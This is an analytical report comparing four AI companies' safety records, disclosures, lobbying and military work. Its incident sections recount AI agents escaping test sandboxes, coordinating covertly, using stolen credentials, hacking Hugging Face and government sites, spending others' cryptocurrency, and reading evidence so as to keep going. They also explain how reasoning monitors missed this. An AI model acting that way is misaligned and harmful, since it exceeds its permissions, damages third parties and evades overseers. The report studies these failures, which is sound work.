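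If the allegations are correct, OpenAI's most serious safeguard failure involved Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a serious weakness because people in distress are likely to have them. It introduced parental controls the next month and began work on estimating users' ages. Other families have since brought similar cases.

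Google has faced lawsuits over two chatbots. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, sued Character.AI and Google. Google did not run the service, but it had licensed the technology and rehired Character.AI's founders. The companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026. Two months later, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, sued Google, alleging that its own chatbot, Gemini, had fed his son's delusions and encouraged his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

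Altman and Hassabis had warned mainly about harm on a much larger scale than such deaths. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how careful each company is, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have more users in crisis than one with a few million. Both companies base their defence on the chatbot having offered a helpline. If the conversation then continued as before, as the families allege, the safeguard detected the danger but did little to reduce it.

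Amodei has long warned about misuse by hostile states, and the best-known misuse of Claude appears to be an example. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September. It closed the accounts and alerted victims while it investigated, but took about two months to tell the public.

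### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability, but meant to keep the models off the internet. The models got out, broke into OpenAI's own research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

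The agents (copies of a model working on their own) were trying to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. When agents got stuck, they kept looking for answers elsewhere. They found a way to leave messages for one another, divided up the work and passed on stolen credentials. Most already had the answers they needed but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score the test. The attack did not improve their results.

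Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over attacking an outside company, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation even though no human had given any. Individual agents' reservations were not a reliable safeguard once others in the group were willing to continue.

Of the incidents in the public record, this one most resembles the loss of control that the leaders describe, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It had important limits, since the agents were trying to get test answers rather than power or survival, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. But it did not know for 11 days after they regained internet access.

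The Hugging Face breach was also foreseeable, as OpenAI largely concedes. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff opened a security investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training. Within days, the agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.

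OpenAI also used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests, where it might have prevented the attack. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That calculation may somewhat overstate the software's effectiveness, because OpenAI had since improved it with knowledge of the incident.

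Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. That was fast, but the attack was already public and Hugging Face would have kept looking for the source.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published 91 pages of their own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of the attack but not the missed warnings in May or the six days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, so outsiders know more about what the agents did than about why the company failed to stop them.

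OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all its more capable models when they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, and it delayed its largest planned training run at considerable cost.

### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's 19 cases

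OpenAI's conduct looks worse in a case that at first attracted less attention. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

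OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The company told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and about four weeks after recording it, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. Australia's prime minister still said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

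Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, earlier that September, but Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared its early findings. A short delay to establish the facts is reasonable, but the agency needed to know that an AI system had exploited a weakness in its website, even before OpenAI could give a detailed account.

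OpenAI had also not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers revealed the posts on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed them and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

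OpenAI then released the rules on 16 September, along with six new cases (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). They cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved cooperation between AI systems, including during development. In early October, Altman said that more cases would follow but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

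OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, a model took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had denied it access. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both models had questioned in their reasoning whether to go ahead.

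The hospital case also suggests that faulty grading is a cause. A second AI system was grading the model's work, and it marked some answers correct even though the model had got them by breaking in. If a grader rewards successful cheating, training makes cheating more likely. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that this also explains the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found that a related kind of cheating had increased during the research model's training and had earned rewards. In October, one of OpenAI's automated graders itself tried to file fraudulent reports. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, but it still uses AI systems to supervise other AI systems.

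### Claude and Gemini in the same faulty tests

Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills for AI companies, mistakenly left some of its tests connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later said the cases it ran for all four developers were part of one problem. She argues that much of what looked like four companies losing control of their models came from one supplier's faulty test setup.

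Anthropic's experience suggests that the models deserve more blame than this implies. On 30 July 2026, after searching 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. At the time, it thought they were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by Claude. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no internet connection, and in their written reasoning they often described the real internet as a simulation.

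In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the incidents many times with different evidence available to the model. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

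Amodei's January essay had warned of much the same fault, a model that treats the real world as a game, but Anthropic had not designed a test for it. The company admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitoring software it tried afterwards would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the software to conclude that nobody was at risk.

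Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. Its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. It has added tests based on the incidents, strengthened its monitoring and set conditions for outside testers. METR is investigating all four incidents. Anthropic has given it access to staff and allowed them to share confidential information, considerably more access than OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face report. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still did serious harm about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

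Google's case came to light last. In May, Gemini broke into three companies while trying to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed this on 18 September. Its security vice president, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Irregular says it told the AI companies in late July, which means Google waited about seven weeks. But 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's report, says Irregular told Google in May, which would make the delay about four months. Both accounts say Google confirmed the break-ins only after the newspaper had learned of them.

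The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google did not think it had to tell the public about the hacks. Google did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misaligned because the model had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company's systems. The company compared Gemini to an ethical hacker, who looks for weaknesses to help companies fix them.

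Stopping is much better than carrying on, but three good outcomes are weak evidence. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran that incident, the model continued the attack most of the time, and the company concluded that the first outcome may have been luck. Google would need to run the same experiment on Gemini to support its claim. The comparison with ethical hackers fails because they have permission.

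Google's account contains no sign of deception, the danger Hassabis has singled out. But outside researchers can't study a model's escape from a test if the developer decides it isn't worth reporting.

### Comparing what the companies disclosed

| Incident | When the company knew | When the public knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Early signs in late May; link to the attack on 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI then identified its models |
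| OpenAI: Medicare website | By 12 August | By 24 September | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Before September | 4 September | Outside researchers published it |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic announced them |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | August | September | Anthropic announced it |
| Google: three companies | Late July, or May by another account | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal contacted Google |
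| xAI | No incident of this kind known | | |

A company that looks for incidents and publishes them will appear to have more of them. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One searches all its records and publishes 20, while the other searches a tenth of its own and publishes the two it finds. Anyone who compared the published counts would judge the second company ten times safer.

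It is fairer to compare how widely each company searched, how soon it told those affected, and how often somebody else told the public first. Anthropic did best by these measures, although government testers, not Anthropic, reported a further incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a British test. Anthropic acknowledged the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and promised to analyse it. OpenAI searched very widely, but only after the Hugging Face attack, and was slow to tell some of those affected. It now publishes even minor cases. Google took the longest to explain what had happened, although it had the least to account for.

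xAI is the hardest to place. It has explained some of Grok's failures in public, but those had happened in front of millions of people and it could hardly have hidden them. It was not among the four developers whose models escaped Irregular's tests, and it is not known to have disclosed any case of a model breaking out of a test or entering another organisation's systems.

Grok may never have done so, or xAI may not have looked. xAI's recent model cards describe hacking tests with the safeguards off and an agent that worked alone for five hours on the company's own software. Its rivals' models went wrong under those conditions. Readers could learn much more from xAI's silence if the company published how many such runs it has searched, what it searched for, and whether anyone outside the company checked the results.

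## Laws, lobbying and military contracts

A company can usually keep an incident private unless the law requires a report, so its dealings with lawmakers are a good test of its leader's warnings. Anthropic has backed the most regulation, though a federal bill it drafted in 2026 was weaker than the rules Amodei had called for a few months earlier. OpenAI went from asking for licences to opposing them, and has since partly returned to its earlier position. Google has resisted state bills, while Hassabis has proposed a standards body. xAI has taken few public positions and has sued at least three states over their AI laws.

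### What the laws and bills require

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than any state law now in force. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by size and ignored how people used them.

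A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects staff who report catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot block a release.

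New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that rule before signing the act in December. The final version is close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classes all three as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

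The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models one way to comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and calls for a safety framework, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. A company that declines to sign the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

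The United States has no comparable federal law. A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in July. The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

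By early December Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers use them. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would seem to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

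### Who supported them

In the table, "no known position" means only that the company has no known public position. The table leaves out the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, which were only days old.

| Law or bill | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Musk supported it personally | Opposed | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed |
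| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | No known position | Sought a way to comply through other rules; welcomed the law once signed | Supported | Did not endorse it; its trade groups opposed it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | No known position | Expressed support at signing | Expressed support at signing | Did not endorse it; its trade groups opposed it |
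| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | No known position | Moved towards support | Supported | No known endorsement |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, 2026) | No known position | Supported parts, including audits | Circulated its own draft, weaker in most respects | No known position |

### Musk's support and xAI's lawsuits

Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. He said supporting it was a "tough call" that would upset some people. The bill would have applied to xAI as its models grew, so he was backing a burden on his own company. This is the clearest evidence that he would accept legal limits on xAI.

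xAI is not known to have backed SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though all three ask for less than the bill Musk had supported. Silence is better than lobbying against a bill, and no company has to comment on every one. But Musk owns a social network and has ready access to politicians, so a public endorsement would have been easy for him.

xAI's response to the EU code fits Musk's warnings better. It signed the chapter on catastrophic risks and refused the other two, saying that parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. A company worried mainly about extinction could reasonably make that choice. xAI has been less willing to disclose how it builds its models. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

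xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems, a case in which the US Justice Department intervened. Its lawsuit against Minnesota followed the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. In May 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. According to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, it accepted that the state may ban the distribution of such images without consent. It argued that this law also covers images people make of themselves or agree to, defines intimate body parts too broadly, and gives no protection to a company that tries in good faith to prevent abuse.

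A federal judge twice refused to suspend the law. The judge reasoned that if xAI had truly feared irreparable harm, it would not have waited almost three months after the law passed to act, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That order does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

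xAI's point about good faith has some merit. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, so a company that stopped 99,999 of 100,000 illegal requests could still owe half a million dollars for the last one. But Grok was nowhere near that standard in January, when it granted most of the requests Reuters journalists made after X had announced its restrictions. xAI was using its lawyers against a rule aimed at harm that its own product had caused.

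### OpenAI's changes of position

Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to license AI developers. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. The policies are very similar, since a licence is a form of government approval. By then Chinese competitors had advanced a good deal, which gave him more reason to worry about delay, but nothing had made the technology safer.

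OpenAI's position on state AI laws changed too. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models. In August 2025, with SB 53 close to passing, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI could have met that condition through its existing practices. It welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it, and it also moved towards supporting Illinois's SB 315.

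In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that requires independent audits. It was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lehane's endorsement came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it needed no outside checks.

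The same week, OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of separate negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared those talks would let the industry regulate itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups then wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. Readers can therefore infer little about OpenAI's position from its general support for regulation until it is clear who would write the standards.

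In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation and opposes those who want strict state laws. It started with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

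OpenAI says it does not fund any such group, and Brockman is entitled to spend his own money. But when OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act as Hochul signed it, Brockman, the company's president, was helping to pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill would probably have given the campaign more attention than the statement of support.

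### Hassabis's standards body and Google's lobbying

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led body to test frontier models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that companies would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He wanted it running by the end of the year. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the reviews could later become a condition of selling a model, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

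None of the four companies has an independent organisation examining its tests, and the plan would create one. Musk and Altman both praised the plan. But AI companies could ignore Hassabis's body in its early stages, whereas FINRA has power because brokers who deal with the public have to join. A review that begins 30 days before release would also have come too late to stop OpenAI's unreleased model from attacking Hugging Face during internal testing.

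At the G7 summit in June, AI executives had offered the member countries' leaders a similar arrangement, in which companies and governments would jointly oversee standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept only if the standards were enforceable and governments and civil society helped write them. Hassabis's plan meets part of that condition, since the federal government would oversee the body, but enforcement would depend on the voluntary stage ending.

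Google's lobbying has been less ambitious. The company opposed SB 1047, and trade groups that represent it fought SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In 2026 it again disagreed with Anthropic, this time over a Massachusetts bill that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

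These positions are partly compatible. Hassabis wants one standard with international reach, and a company may prefer that to different rules in 50 states. But no federal law existed when Google and its allies opposed these bills, so each defeat would have left developers with fewer obligations and no national rules to replace the state ones. Hassabis does not control Google's lobbying, which legislators in Massachusetts have to deal with whatever he proposes, and his proposal may be an attempt to influence Google as well as the federal government.

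### Anthropic's laws, money and leaked bill

Anthropic was lukewarm about SB 1047, but it endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it and supported the New York and Illinois laws. Amodei's explanation is that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, while transparency laws would produce evidence for better rules later. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was a large sum for one company, but much less than Leading the Future had raised.

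In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the time for transparency alone had passed. He compared AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can keep on the ground. His essay, published with a legislative proposal from Anthropic, called for:

1. mandatory tests by a qualified third party for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research;
2. government power to block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks in those four areas, with protection against political favouritism;
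3. strong security to stop anyone stealing a model;
4. prompt reports of safety incidents.

This was close to the licensing Altman had once requested and later rejected. In the *Financial Times*, he instead proposed an international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* noted that of the three leaders, only Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the first day.

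Four months later, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It fell well short of the essay. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had helped pass.

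Blocking a model under the draft would have been slow. If an evaluator reported that a new model could guide a novice through making a virus, Amodei's June plan would let the government stop the release based on that report. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to build its own case and take it to a federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

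There is a more sympathetic reading. Amodei had asked in June for protection against arbitrary decisions, which a court can provide, and Anthropic had recently dealt with a hostile government when the Pentagon blacklisted it in March. Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated research. But a company that thinks AI may soon improve itself faster than people can control it should not want a regulator whose rules only Congress can update. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

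### Would regulation favour the largest companies?

Critics attribute Anthropic's support for regulation to self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself and shut out competitors. Axios made a related point about the proposals of all three leaders. It said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a certification process, which would be much harder for a start-up or an open-source developer.

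The charge is weaker against the laws that have passed. SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, so a start-up with 20 employees is exempt from most of them. Testing rules based on computing power, such as Amodei's, threaten competition more, because a young company might spend heavily on training a large model before it had much revenue. Exempting small developers would reduce that problem, but it would also exempt any dangerous model they built.

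Self-interest cannot fully explain the record. Google and OpenAI are large enough to benefit from the same barriers, yet both fought SB 1047. Anthropic may gain from regulation and still be right that it is necessary. The leaked bill is more worrying evidence about Anthropic's motives, because the company was asking for weaker limits on itself.

### The retreat from limits on military work

The companies' arguments with lawmakers are mostly about limits that others want to place on them, but in dealing with the military they have had to decide which of their own limits to keep.

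OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it removed those words from its policy. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. The announcement, which Hassabis co-wrote, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded each of the four companies a contract worth up to $200 million.

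Military contracts were a bigger change of position for Hassabis and Musk than for the other two leaders, because both signed a pledge in 2018 never to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human intervention. A contract for office software or intelligence analysis doesn't break that pledge, but the pledge becomes harder to keep once the customer may use the model for anything the law allows.

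### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. The next month, xAI accepted such terms for classified work. Anthropic would not drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February.

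The word "lawful" matters because the law lags behind the technology. Amodei argued in his June essay that AI could infer every citizen's private thoughts by analysing widely available information on a huge scale, and that current civil liberties law was not written to address this. A government could therefore carry out the surveillance he fears without breaking the law.

Anthropic lost the contract, which SentiSense's *Pentagon Upholds Blacklisting of AI Firm Anthropic* valued at $200 million, and President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", which bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI had signed its own deal within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic, according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal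 and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected, so the contract's limits depend heavily on what the law already forbids.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, and the results conflict. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted illegally and had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explained, but it could not use a contract dispute to punish the company more widely.

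On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court's reasons were that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way. It is a problem for a commander not to know in advance whether a tool will do what is asked, but the simplest remedy is to buy a different tool, which requires no finding that the supplier endangers national security.

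On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would. Whatever the outcome, the dispute is the clearest example of one of the four companies accepting a large loss to keep a safety limit. It also bears directly on one of Amodei's warnings, that a government could use AI to seize power.

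But the limits Anthropic defended are narrow, and critics object to the work it was willing to continue. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Journalists reported that the military had also used it in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current AI too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve it.

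A rule that a person must approve each attack may also protect fewer people than it seems to. If a model proposes 300 targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer who approves them has 96 seconds for each. The weapon is not fully autonomous, so Anthropic's prohibition would not apply, but the officer could do little to catch the model's mistakes. Amodei argues that democracies need advanced AI to defend themselves against autocracies that will use it without such limits. This is a serious argument for supplying the Pentagon, and it resembles the reason all four companies give for building dangerous models, which is that somebody less careful would otherwise build them first.

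## Calls to slow AI development in 2026 and what each company did

The belief that somebody less careful would build the technology anyway gives every company a reason not to slow down first. Still, all four leaders expressed some support for a slower pace in 2026. Musk did so nine days before xAI released a larger model. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work for days or weeks, but these pauses were small. By one estimate, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

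Most of the calls were for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more narrowly, as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a chosen level of capability. By that definition, a pause counts as pacing only if it changes when more dangerous systems arrive.

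### From Davos to the employee letter

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would give society a better chance of getting AI right, but would require coordination. He also told an interviewer that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in. Amodei, on a panel with Hassabis, said he would also prefer a slower timetable, but he saw no way to enforce one while rival countries were building the same technology at a similar speed. Neither man offered to slow his own company's work before others agreed to do the same.

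Anthropic and OpenAI published more formal positions in June, a day apart. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and said its research institute would help build the means for a credible slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic set two conditions. The leading developers would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Anthropic loosely modeled this on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules.

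Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down. He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The statement was compatible with that, because Anthropic could wait indefinitely for its conditions to be met.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told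 Nolan that they did not want a pause.

Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, though OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Soon after publication, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a count of signatories by company (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By that count, which used LinkedIn's figures for workforce size, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He found xAI conspicuously missing.

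The letter does not ask for more because, it argues, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. Preparing those tools is sensible even for people who doubt that anyone will need them.

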